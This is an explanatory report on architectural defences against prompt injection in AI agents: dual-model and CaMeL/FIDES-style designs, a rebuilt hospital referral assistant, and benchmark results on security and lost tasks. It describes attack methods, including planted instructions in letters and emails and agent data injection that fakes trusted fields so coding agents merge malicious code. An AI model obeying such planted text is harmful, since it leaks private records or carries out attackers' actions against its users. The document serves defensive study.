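An action selector uses the model only to translate a request into one of a fixed list of actions, and never returns the results to the model. A shop's chatbot might be limited to fetching a link to the customer's last order and pointing to the page for changing a password. Text hidden in the order database cannot hijack the model, because the model never reads the database. Someone who tampers with the request can still trigger the wrong action, so every action on the list has to be safe.

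Under plan-then-execute, the model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any results. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, it plans to read the calendar and then write one email to the boss's address. An injection in a calendar entry cannot add another call, but it can change what the email says. An injection can do more damage if the planned tools are powerful. If the plan is to find and move files, for example, it could make the agent move sensitive ones to a public drive.

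In map-reduce, a separate copy of the model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as whether the document is an invoice. Ordinary code, or a model that receives only those answers, then combines them. A malicious document can cause the model to mislabel it as an invoice, but it cannot change the answers about the other documents.

The dual model pattern is a more general version of map-reduce. A model with tools plans the actions and sends untrusted text to a model without tools. The first model can pass on the second model's answers but cannot read them. An injection in the text therefore cannot reach the first model, but it can falsify the answers that the actions use.

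In code-then-execute, the model writes a short program before it reads anything untrusted. The program can call tools, pass text to models that have no tools, and include loops and conditions, so it can handle more tasks than a fixed list of calls. An injection cannot rewrite the program, but it can change the values the program processes and, through them, which branch the program takes.

Context minimisation limits the effect of malicious text in the user's own request. Most of the other patterns rely on that request being trustworthy. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds text meant to make it offer a huge discount. The model turns the message into a database query, the software deletes the message from the model's input, and the model writes its reply from the query's results. The message can still distort the query. If the model also summarised the message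 before the deletion, the summary can pass injected instructions on to later steps.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining patterns, since no single one is likely to cover every threat.

### The dual model design

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, wanted an assistant that could update his to-do list with the action items from a colleague's latest email. Such an assistant has to read text from outside and also use tools on private data. His design splits it into a privileged model, which plans and calls tools, and a quarantined model, which has no tools and only processes text. Ordinary software, the controller, passes material between them. With this design, the request would run as follows:

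1. The privileged model asks the controller for the colleague's latest email.
2. The controller stores the email under a name, such as VAR1, and gives the privileged model only the name.
3. The privileged model asks for the action items in VAR1. The controller sends the email to the quarantined model and stores the answer as VAR2.
4. The privileged model calls the to-do tool with VAR2 as the new entry, and the controller puts in the actual text as it makes the call.

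If the email contains an instruction to delete all messages, the quarantined model may try to follow it but has no tool for deleting them. At worst, VAR2 contains something other than the action items. The to-do list is then untrusted too, and any model that later reads it needs the same protection.

In the original design, the privileged model never reads what the quarantined model writes, with one exception. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that the design allows the privileged model to see restricted outputs. A yes or no, for instance, cannot contain an instruction.

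The design's main weakness is that nothing checks the contents of the variables. For example, a user might ask the system to "Send Bob the document he requested in our last meeting". If the quarantined model looks up Bob's address and the document's title in the meeting notes, an injection in the notes can make it return a stranger's address or the title of a confidential file. The privileged model cannot detect this because it handles both values without reading them, so the controller sends the file.

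### CaMeL

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues set out to close this gap with CaMeL, the system they presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Willison, who credits it with fixing a flaw in his own design, explains that CaMeL converts the user's command into steps in a Python-like language. It then checks the inputs and outputs of each step, to make sure that data goes only where it should. A simplified program for the request about Bob might look like this:

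```
notes   = find_meeting_notes(with = "Bob")
address = quarantined_model("Bob's email address", notes)
title   = quarantined_model("Title of the document Bob asked for", notes)
file    = find_file(title)
send_email(to = address, attach = file)
```

The planning model writes all five lines before the system opens the notes. As the program runs, the system labels each value with its source and other information. The address and the title come from the notes, so both carry the notes' label, and the file the program finds by that title can carry the same label. Before the last line runs, ordinary code checks the labels against a written policy. If the policy accepts only recipients from the user's request or address book, the code stops the email, whatever the notes contain.

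*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL in a normal mode and in a strict mode that also tracks implicit flows, where data affects an action without being copied into it. For example, a program might send Bob a standard reminder only if the notes mention a deadline. The reminder contains nothing from the notes, but whether Bob receives it depends on them, so strict tracking gives the reminder the same label as the notes.

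The guarantee is only as good as the policy. Someone has to decide which labels are acceptable in each argument of each tool, and a missing rule can let an unsafe call through even if every label is correct.

### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a similar system built by Microsoft researchers. Its plan is less fixed, because the planning model chooses one tool call at a time and can react to some of what it finds. FIDES gives every piece of data an integrity label, which marks it as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read it.

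When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is trusted only if both pieces are, and only people who may read both may read the result. For example, if the nurse, the specialist and the GP may read a letter, and the nurse, the specialist and the pharmacist may read a test result, then only the nurse and the specialist may read a summary of the two.

Before each tool call, ordinary code can apply two rules:

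- A consequential call may go ahead only if it is based on trusted data.
- A call that sends data out may go ahead only if R ⊆ S, where R is the set of people who will receive the data and S is the set of people allowed to read it.

The first rule stops an injected letter from making the assistant write to a GP. The second rule alone would not stop this, but it would keep the message free of anything the GP isn't allowed to read. The first rule can also apply to only part of a call. For example, a policy might require a trusted recipient but allow untrusted text in the body.

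These rules would soon stop an ordinary agent from doing its job. Nobody can tell which words in a model's input influenced its output, so FIDES gives the output the combined label of everything the model has read. After one untrusted email, every later decision in the conversation would count as untrusted. FIDES avoids this by hiding a tool result in a variable, as in the dual model design, but only if showing the result would change the conversation's label. For example, the planner might see the date the mail system assigned to an email, but a variable name in place of the body.

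Sometimes the next step depends on the hidden text. Costa and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, create the calendar event. The planner sends the hidden emails to an isolated model that may answer only yes or no. If the answer is yes, the isolated model extracts the details into a second variable, and the planner passes that variable to the calendar tool without reading it.

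Constrained decoding limits the model's answer to yes or no. Each time the model picks a token, the software rules out every token that would break the required format, so the email cannot make the model answer with a sentence. FIDES can also record the answer's format in its label, with formats ranked by how much information they can carry. A yes or no carries at most 1 bit, while free text has no fixed limit. A policy can then let an untrusted yes trigger an action but refuse an untrusted paragraph. One bit is too little to deliver a new instruction, but the answer may still be wrong, and an email that misleads the isolated model can put a false meeting in the calendar.

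Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's simulated agent tasks. After correcting some misjudged cases, they counted 152 successful injections against a basic agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks switched off, and none with the checks on. The hidden variables alone did not guarantee security, because the planner could still open them.

The test has two limitations. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels matched the attacks perfectly. A hospital has no list of the attacks it will face, and if it wrongly labels a source as trusted, the checks let that source's instructions through. The researchers also left constrained decoding out of the tested version because few of the tasks needed it, so the test provides little evidence about typed answers.

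Hiding data can also lead the planner to guess. In one banking task, the agent was supposed to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. The transaction descriptions were in variables the planner did not open, so it classified a payment as suspicious based on its size and changed the password. The planner broke no rule because it had used only trusted fields.

FIDES enforces a property called explicit secrecy, which prevents the agent from copying private data to the wrong place but doesn't prevent an observer from inferring that data from the agent's actions. If an assistant writes to the cancer clinic only when a record contains a cancer diagnosis, anyone who can see that it wrote learns the diagnosis. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because a property that also covered inference would, in effect, forbid the agent from taking any publicly visible action after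 reading something private.

According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, earlier agents of this kind, including CaMeL and FIDES, assume that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy. The Reprompt attack on Copilot would have violated that assumption because its first instruction arrived as user input.

### The rebuilt referral assistant

The hospital can use a simpler design than either system, because every referral letter goes through the same steps. Its programmers can write the plan once, so no model has to do any planning.

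```
letter  = inbox.next()                           # untrusted
patient = registry.find(letter.portal_number)    # ordinary code
record  = records.open(patient)                  # no model reads this

fields = reading_model(letter.text, allowed = {  # no tools, no memory
    reason:  [skin, bowel, heart, eyes, other],
    urgency: [routine, urgent, same_day]
})

if not valid(fields):
    worklist.add_unsorted(letter)                # a nurse sorts it
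    stop

worklist.add(patient, letter, fields.urgency)    # <-- A FALSE BUT VALID

#     URGENCY PASSES HERE
mail.send(patient.address, TEXT_LETTER_RECEIVED)

if not record.has(TEST_FOR[fields.reason]):
    mail.send(patient.registered_practice, TEXT_TEST_MISSING)
```

The reading model can return 5 × 3 = 15 combinations of values, which is just under 4 bits. The contents of a letter cannot determine whose record the software opens, who receives a message or what the message says. The earlier attempt to obtain a neighbour's history would fail because the reading model has no record to copy and no way to send one.

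A false referral in the neighbour's name still opens the neighbour's record, but the messages go to the neighbour and the neighbour's own practice. The message about a missing test reveals whether the hospital holds that result, which is an implicit flow of the kind FIDES permits. The hospital can accept this flow if the practice is allowed to see the result anyway.

The nurse no longer gets a written summary, only the letter with two fields beside it. The hospital could have another model, one with no access to tools, write a summary and show it as plain text without links or images. That would be more convenient for the nurse, but it would also let an attacker who plants instructions in a letter influence the wording of the summary the nurse reads.

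The design does not protect the priority, because `valid` cannot check whether "routine" is right for this patient. An attacker can therefore delay someone's appointment just by getting the priority set to "routine".

The design also does not fully isolate the letters from one another. Each letter gets a fresh copy of the reading model, but the letters all compete for places on the same worklist.

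If the record shows a recent abnormal scan, ordinary code can set a minimum priority that no letter can lower. This helps only patients whose danger is already on record, and many referrals concern something new.

### What ten case studies leave open

The hospital's remaining problem is common. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply their patterns to ten applications and assess the security of most of the designs. For each application, the table lists the most secure design that can still perform most of the task.

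| Application | Design | What an attacker can still do, according to the paper |
|---|---|---|
| File assistant | Dual model or map-reduce | Get a malicious file moved to the wrong place |
| Database analyst | Plan-then-execute with a sandbox | Extract data through the analysis and charts |
| Email and calendar assistant | Dual model | Tamper with the text of a reply |
| Product recommender | Map-reduce | Make a review praise its product in every category |
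| CV screening | Map-reduce with dual model | Raise a candidate's own ranking |
| Medication leaflet chatbot | Context minimisation | Make it leave out a relevant warning |
| Customer service chatbot | Action selector | Trigger the wrong request from the list, presumably a harmless one |
| Software engineering agent | Dual model with strict formats | Get an injection through the format, which is unlikely |
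| Booking assistant | Dual model or code-then-execute | Nothing named |
| Medical diagnosis chatbot | Context minimisation with fixed fields | Nothing named |

The paper states outright that six of the ten designs leave a weakness, and it considers the weakness in two others minor or unlikely. It names none for the remaining two, but they may still have weaknesses. In the booking assistant, an isolated model rates each hotel, and the hotel's description could sway that rating. The diagnosis chatbot turns a patient's account into fixed fields, and the account may be false.

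Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that some of these attacks gain the attacker little more than honest-looking text would. A candidate can also rise in the ranking by sending an impressive CV, and a seller can post a glowing review. On this view, isolation reduces prompt injection to ordinary lying, which employers and shops faced before they used language models.

The comparison is fair for the influence a text has on other texts, but it understates what an injection adds. A liar has to put a false symptom in the letter, where a nurse can question it. A hidden instruction can make the model return "routine" for a letter that describes bleeding, so the field no longer matches the letter. A nurse who relies on the field will miss the mismatch, which reading the letter would reveal.

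### Attacks that give no orders

Attackers can also mislead a model without giving it any instruction. Choi and colleagues call one form of this agent data injection. They divide what an agent reads into instructions *I*, trusted data *D*ₜ and untrusted data *D*ᵤ. Trusted data includes facts that the software itself supplies, such as the sender of an email or the record of which tools have run. The attacker can only add text *A* to the untrusted part. In an ordinary injection, the model behaves as if *A* belonged to the instructions:

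LLM(*I*, (*D*ₜ, *D*ᵤ + *A*)) ≈ LLM(*I* + *A*, (*D*ₜ, *D*ᵤ))

In agent data injection, it behaves as if *A* belonged to the trusted data:

LLM(*I*, (*D*ₜ, *D*ᵤ + *A*)) ≈ LLM(*I*, (*D*ₜ + *A*, *D*ᵤ))

An agent can keep doing what the user asked while relying on facts an attacker supplied. This is possible because software marks the boundaries between fields with punctuation, which a conventional program reads by strict rules but a language model interprets loosely. The model may mistake imitation punctuation inside an email for the start of a second email from someone else. In one demonstration, text in a proposed code change led three widely used coding agents to act as if they had already inspected the code, and they moved to merge a malicious change.

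Choi and colleagues then ran 108 such attacks on AgentDojo against agents built on GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. Ordinary injections almost never worked on these agents, with success rates between 0 and 0.7 percent whatever the defence. The new attacks did far better:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1% |
| Filter on incoming text | 50.0% |
| Model that checks the agent's actions | 45.4% |
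| Plan-then-execute | 40.7% |
| Random codes in field names | 28.7% |
| CaMeL as a plain dual model, without labels | 25.0% |
| CaMeL with labels, normal mode | 23.1% |
| Policy on each tool call | 22.2% |
| CaMeL with labels, strict mode | 0% |

The filter recognised none of the 108 attacks, since they contain no instructions. Plan-then-execute helped little because the attacks change the data the plan uses, not the plan itself. In the dual model version of CaMeL, the quarantined model extracted false values, and the privileged model passed them on without reading them.

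In normal mode, the labels stopped fewer attacks than they should have, which Choi and colleagues traced to a bug. When the quarantined model extracted a value, the software dropped the label marking it as untrusted, so the policy check let it through. A programming error can make a deterministic safeguard fail every time. Strict mode blocked every attack, but its agent completed only about a third of its ordinary tasks.

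The attacks work on real products. The Hacker News reported in July that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had confirmed the attack was valid, and that the researchers had not heard of any fix. It found no public report of anyone using the attack outside research.

The hospital's original assistant looks vulnerable to this kind of attack because it reads the letter and the patient's record in one input. Text in a letter could imitate an entry in the record, such as a normal result for a test that the hospital never did. The rebuilt assistant prevents this by giving its reading model only the letter and using ordinary code to get the patient's identity and test results from the hospital's own systems.

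A false urgency level can still get through, even without a forgery. Choi and colleagues distinguish their attack from cases where a model takes in a false claim but correctly identifies it as part of an untrusted text. A letter that invents a symptom is one of these simpler cases, and the reading model can return "same-day" without confusing any fields.

Strict labels would record that the urgency came from an untrusted letter, but they would not make the answer more reliable. A policy could use the labels to block that urgency from reordering the worklist. Like the privilege-drop rule, that would protect the queue by giving up the sorting. The hospital has to let letters influence the order in some way, so it needs evidence from outside the letter, such as the record, a call to the practice or a nurse's own reading.

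### Short hints across the boundary

Fixed fields suit the hospital because it knows in advance what it needs from a letter. An agent that fixes software bugs doesn't know in advance what it needs from a bug report, since each report may matter for a different reason. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the separation for such tasks by letting a little free text through.

Their design has two nearly identical agents. The Explore Agent reads the untrusted material but cannot take privileged actions, and the Safe Agent takes those actions but never sees the material. At each step, the Explore Agent reads what the Safe Agent has done so far and may send it a hint, with a limit of 100 or 200 characters depending on the test. The hint can be this short because it only has to supply what the Safe Agent lacks for its next step. In formal terms, the Safe Agent chooses its action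 as

*A* = π(*T*, *H*, *I*), with length(*H*) ≤ *b*

where *T* is the trusted material, *H* the hint, *I* the history of the work so far and *b* the limit. The aim is for *A* to be close to what an unprotected agent would have done with the full text. The Explore Agent's instructions ask for such a hint, but nothing in the system calculates the best one.

The security argument relies on the observation that successful attacks on the strongest current models tend to need long texts. A separate detector screens each hint, and the Safe Agent's instructions warn it to treat hints as background information. These are the probabilistic defences that the dual model design was meant to replace, although they now apply to a much narrower channel. A 100-character hint made of ordinary keyboard characters can carry up to about 650 bits, compared with fewer than 4 for the hospital's two fields.

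Hu and colleagues tested this opening on 232 bug-fixing tasks with GPT-5.2. Fixed attacks in the bug reports succeeded 97 percent of the time against an unprotected agent but never against the pair. The researchers then designed an attack for this system, using an automated attacker to refine 20 malicious hints. Further text in the bug report made the Explore Agent copy such a hint word for word every time, but none of the 20 hints made the Safe Agent misbehave in its next step.

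When the researchers combined the two parts and ran whole tasks, malicious hints got past the detector in 57 of 232 tasks, and in 11 of those (4.7 percent of the total) the Safe Agent carried out the attacker's action. They reran each of those 11 tasks five times, and the attack never succeeded, so they concluded that the failures were random. But 55 runs without a successful attack cannot rule out a success rate of about 5 percent, and an attacker can file more than one bug report. Hu and colleagues state that the design offers no formal guarantee.

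The relaxation makes sense when the agent cannot do the work without it. In the comparison, the privileged agent fixed none of the bugs when it received no hints, because it had no information about what was wrong. The referral assistant would gain much less, since its two fields already hold what the scheduling software needs. The relaxation would also add a risk, because 100 characters are more than enough to describe a symptom the patient does not have.

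## What the restrictions cost and how organisations choose

An agent that gets no information from a bug report cannot fix the bug, and milder restrictions also limit what an agent can do. Some tasks become impossible because the agent has to choose its steps before it reads the document that determines them. Others are done less well. For example, the rebuilt referral assistant gives the nurse two fields instead of a summary. Filters also flag some harmless text. Extra model calls take time and money, and programmers have to write policies, labels and tool descriptions.

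A task with fixed steps and a fixed answer format avoids most of these drawbacks. Picking one of five reasons and one of three urgency levels takes a single model call with or without tools, so the hospital loses almost nothing by removing the tools.

### The AgentDojo test

Much of the evidence on lost work comes from one test, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It gives agents 97 tasks in four simulated settings: an office with email, calendar and files (40 tasks), the messaging service Slack (21), a travel agency (20) and a bank (16). One task is to pay a bill stored in a file. To determine whether the agent succeeded, ordinary code checks its answer and the state of the simulated mailboxes, bookings or accounts. The researchers did not use a language model as the judge because an injection that hijacked the agent might hijack the judge too.

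They then combined the tasks with attackers' goals, such as sending money to an attacker's account, to make 629 attack cases. Each agent gets three scores: the share of tasks it completes without an attack, the share it completes under attack, and the attack success rate.

One defence, the tool filter, is a simple form of isolation. The model picks the tools it will need before it reads anything untrusted, and it cannot use the others afterwards. This cut the attack success rate on GPT-4o to 7.5 percent, because many of the tasks only needed tools that read data, while the attacks needed tools that change or send something. The filter fails when the result of one tool call determines which tool is needed next. It also fails when the tools needed for the task are enough to carry out the attack, which was true in 17 percent of the cases.

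### How many tasks isolation loses

CaMeL writes its whole program before opening any untrusted data. In a later version of the CaMeL paper, the system reportedly completed about 77 percent of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84 percent without CaMeL. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival design, reports far lower completion for CaMeL, at 29 of the 97 tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. The table gives results without attacks for CaMeL and two other isolation designs. The FIDES figures are averages of the four settings.

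| Design | Model | Unprotected agent | With the design | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9% | 30.9% | Hu and colleagues |
| Twin Agent | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9% | 62.9% | Hu and colleagues |
| FIDES with policy checks | GPT-4o | 84% | 50% | Costa and colleagues |

To save compute, Hu and colleagues gave CaMeL's planning model three attempts instead of the usual ten. They estimate that this accounts for about four percentage points of the gap from 77 percent, so most of the gap must have another cause. The most likely cause is the planning model itself, because CaMeL needs it to write correct programs.

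In their summary, Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8 percent more tasks than a basic agent. That agent runs under the same policy checks, so the comparison doesn't show how many tasks are lost to the checks. Their table shows that the checks cut the basic agent's completion rate from 84 to 42 percent. A stronger model recovers part of the loss. FIDES completed 41 percent of the travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68 percent with o1, a reasoning model. The policy is also meant to block some of the lost tasks. Several banking tasks, for example, require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is the behaviour that injection attacks rely on.

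Twin Agent completed 61 tasks overall, compared with 60 for the unprotected agent, but it did worse on Slack and better in the other settings. On Slack it completed 14 of 21 tasks, while the unprotected agent completed 19. Each setting has so few tasks that the gains may be due to chance, and the Slack loss is also uncertain.

### Steps that depend on a document

AgentDojo suits agents that plan ahead. Costa and colleagues classify 77 of its 97 tasks as ones where an agent can choose all its tool calls in advance, although many of those still need an isolated model to process some text. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, count only 6 AgentDojo tasks that require the agent to change its plan.

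Their test has 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, all of which need such a change. Each task also includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a notice on a checkout page that the customer must log in first. GPT-4o completed 53 percent of the tasks without a defence and none with CaMeL. The three other models in the main comparison also completed none with CaMeL.

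That zero comes from a test in which every task needed replanning, so it doesn't measure how often an organisation's own tasks would need it. The researchers also told the agents never to ask the user for confirmation, because agents that stopped to ask scored badly, but a real office could allow such questions.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) is a newer comparison whose results fall between these. It tested CaMeL on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, in which one agent hands parts of a professional task to four specialised agents. Running CaMeL on every agent lowered completion by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. One of the researchers, Ilia Shumailov, also helped to develop CaMeL. Better models seem to lose less, but a 13-point drop still leaves many tasks for someone else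 to complete. The experiments left out CaMeL's security policies, which could block further tasks.

Most failures came from committing to a plan before seeing the data. Some would be hard to notice. When an agent could not find data for the requested period, it sometimes returned data for a nearby one, and the program continued without detecting the substitution. Similarly, a hospital program that requested a patient's latest kidney test could receive one from before the illness. An agent that read the result might notice the date, but a fixed program would detect the problem only if a programmer had included a date check.

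On AgentDojo, CaMeL's loss is about 7 points by its developers' figures and 31 points in the test by Hu and colleagues. The loss averages 13 to 22 points on AssetOpsBench, and on AgentDyn CaMeL completes no tasks. The loss depends heavily on the model and on how often the work requires a change of plan, so the hospital cannot rely on a published figure. It could review 200 old referrals and count how often the next step depended on information that no fixed field would have captured.

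### False alarms

Filters, by contrast, reduce task completion by blocking text the agent needs. In the original AgentDojo experiments, a trained detector raised so many false alarms that task completion fell significantly. On the 60 tasks in AgentDyn, GPT-4o completed none and three other models completed one each when using a detector from the same company, because it could not tell helpful instructions from malicious ones. Li and colleagues tested another detector, PromptGuard2, which did little harm when there was no attack. During attacks, it discarded the whole tool result, including the part the agent needed, and GPT-4o's completion rate fell from 60 to 21 percent.

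A guard model that raises more false alarms does not always stop more attacks. *CT0* (2026) reports a small comparison on 32 AgentDojo tasks with two fixed attacks. The unguarded agent completed 23 tasks, and 16 of 64 attack attempts succeeded. One guard model cut successful attacks to 4 but also cut completed tasks to 13. Another cut successful attacks to 2, and the agent still completed 22 tasks. The second guard did better on both measures, so an operator choosing between them would face no trade-off, but their attack success rates alone would not show this.

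### Text that a defence drops

A model can also finish its task but leave something out. If it doesn't obey an instruction planted in its input, it may have handled the instruction as data or ignored it, and both count as successful defences when measured by attack success rate. Ignoring the instruction is a mistake in translation, where the planted text should be translated like the rest. Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) designed a test in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* that distinguishes handling the instruction as data from ignoring it.

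The researchers planted a question in each of 1,168 texts, choosing questions for which the model's output would show how it had handled them. In one task, the model has to list the universities in a document, and the planted question asks which state Stanford University is in. A model that obeys the question answers "California". One that treats it as part of the document adds Stanford to the list, and one that ignores it lists only the other universities. The other tasks were counting, translation and editing. They tested 48 combinations of model, reasoning setting and defence.

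Security is the share of cases in which the model does not answer the question, and fidelity is the share in which it does not ignore the question. No combination of model and defence scored near the top on both. Llama 3.3 70B had 96.5 percent fidelity but 47.8 percent security. SecAlign training raised its security to 99.3 percent but lowered its fidelity to 71.0 percent. Claude Opus 4.6, with no added defence, had 85.2 percent security and 67.7 percent fidelity.

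The fidelity score, however, overstates how well the undefended model performs. It counts refusals and incoherent answers as faithful because they match neither expected output. It also counts responses that include the planted question but answer it too. The researchers also report how often the model handled the planted text as data, and SecAlign raised that figure for Llama from 57.1 to 70.1 percent. The claimed trade-off therefore partly disappears for SecAlign, but it remains for DefensiveTokens, another defence, which lowered the same figure from 50.2 to 37.7 percent on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

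Further training can also reduce the damage. Hermon and colleagues trained a SecAlign model to prefer handling planted text as data over ignoring it. On editing tasks, which the training did not include, the share of planted questions the model ignored fell from 53.5 to 16.8 percent, and it still answered fewer than 1 percent of the planted questions. These questions were fixed in advance, so an attacker who adapts to the model might succeed more often.

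Across all 48 combinations, models handled the planted text as data without obeying it in 72.9 percent of extraction cases, but in only 27.4 percent of editing cases. This supports the hospital's choice of fixed fields. It also suggests that redaction is more vulnerable than extraction, because redaction resembles editing in having to keep everything except the identifying details.

Hermon and colleagues also work out when a system should drop a suspicious sentence. Let α be the probability that the sentence is malicious, C_sec the cost of a hijack and C_fid the cost of losing a genuine sentence. Keeping the sentence has an expected cost of α × C_sec, and dropping it has an expected cost of (1 − α) × C_fid. Dropping it is cheaper when

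α > C_fid / (C_fid + C_sec)

Suppose, using invented figures, that losing a GP's genuine request does 1 unit of harm. If a hijacked assistant can send out any patient's record, doing 99 units of harm, the hospital should filter out every sentence with more than a 1 percent chance of being malicious. If the assistant has no tools and a hijack does 4 units of harm, the threshold rises to 20 percent. Limiting what the model may do therefore lets the hospital filter less strictly and keep more of what GPs write.

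### Computing, delay and engineering

Isolation usually needs more model calls. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) gives costs for 17 tasks in which an agent operates a computer through its screen. With five attempts allowed per task, CaMeL cost $5.40 in total, or about 32 cents a task. Adding a consistency check raised the cost per task to 68 cents. The planning model accounted for most of CaMeL's own cost because it had to write long plans covering every situation it might meet. On bug-fixing tasks, Twin Agent cost about twice as much as an unprotected agent.

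Each extra call also adds delay. Costa and colleagues note that FIDES sends its isolated model one query at a time and runs one tool at a time, and that combining the calls would save time. A few extra seconds would matter little for a referral letter that waits until morning, but could make an assistant useless to a surgeon during an operation.

The engineering work is harder to estimate. A CaMeL program has to handle tool output that no one has seen yet, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of each tool's exact output format. They consider this a modest, one-time job. A hospital would also have to write its policies, and keep the policies and format descriptions up to date as suppliers change their software.

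Connecting several protected agents requires further safeguards. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, in which one agent put text from a database into its request to another. The second agent treated the text as its user's instruction and sent job applicants' details to an outside address. Sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels stopped this, but lowered completion on AssetOpsBench by another 3.2 points on average.

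### A worked trade

Suppose a company gives an agent 10,000 tasks a year, each worth 5 dollars when the agent completes it. (All the amounts in this example are invented.) If isolation lowers completion by 7 percentage points, the company loses 700 tasks, or

10,000 × 0.07 × 5 = 3,500 dollars

Isolation is worth paying for if it prevents a larger expected loss. If a successful attack would cost the company 200,000 dollars, isolation that costs 3,500 dollars a year has to lower the yearly chance of an attack succeeding by more than 1.75 percentage points (3,500 / 200,000). With the 31-point loss that CaMeL had on Gemini 2.5 Flash, isolation would cost 15,500 dollars and would have to lower that chance by more than 7.75 points. Another 30 cents of computing per task would add 3,000 dollars to either cost.

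In the calculation, a failed task costs only 5 dollars. The actual cost is higher if an employee has to redo the work, and higher still if a wrong result goes unnoticed.

The reduction in risk is the hardest number to estimate. In a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attack cases without any isolation. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding from this that isolation has no benefit, because the attacks were fixed and, in a large competition, adaptive attackers had some success against every leading model.

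Even with good numbers, weighing costs against losses suits only an operator that bears both. A shop can weigh failed orders against fraud and change its mind next year. If the hospital skips isolation, it saves money, but a patient whose history leaks bears most of the harm. Counting only the hospital's own losses, such as a fine, would understate that harm. Putting a price on the patient's loss does not solve this, because money cannot make a stranger forget a diagnosis and the patient never agreed to the trade.

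A better approach is to decide first what must never happen, such as a letter causing a record to leave the hospital, and then compare the drawbacks of only the designs that prevent it. The comparison should still count the tasks that the software can no longer do, because losing them also affects patients. For example, a referral that the software cannot sort has to wait for a nurse.

### What organisations do

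Official advice and product settings such as OpenAI's Lockdown Mode show what agencies and vendors recommend, but not what people do when a restriction slows their work.

People seem to loosen a restriction that interrupts them all day, even when they know the risk. Some evidence for this comes from programmers who use coding agents. In the independent survey by Wu and colleagues, most of the careful reviewers admitted that they often approved some kinds of action without looking closely. Anthropic found that users approve the vast majority of permission prompts. Its finding is based on actual behaviour rather than self-reports, but Anthropic was promoting an automated replacement for those prompts. Both findings are consistent with the reports of files damaged after users had switched the prompts off.

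The hospital whose clinicians received too many drug alerts faced a similar problem but chose differently. It withdrew the alert system and redesigned it to interrupt clinicians far less often. This example comes from a single hospital and involves an older kind of software.

Most of this evidence describes individual users, so it cannot show how many organisations limit their agents to narrow tasks, ban certain tools or accept the risk. It is an especially poor guide to how hospitals, utilities and public bodies use agents, because a programmer can often undo a bad change but a hospital cannot recall a record it has sent. A hospital's written policy would not be enough evidence either, because staff may approve messages without reading them even when the policy requires approval for each one. An auditor would need logs showing which tools the agent could use, what it did with them and how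 long staff spent on each approval.
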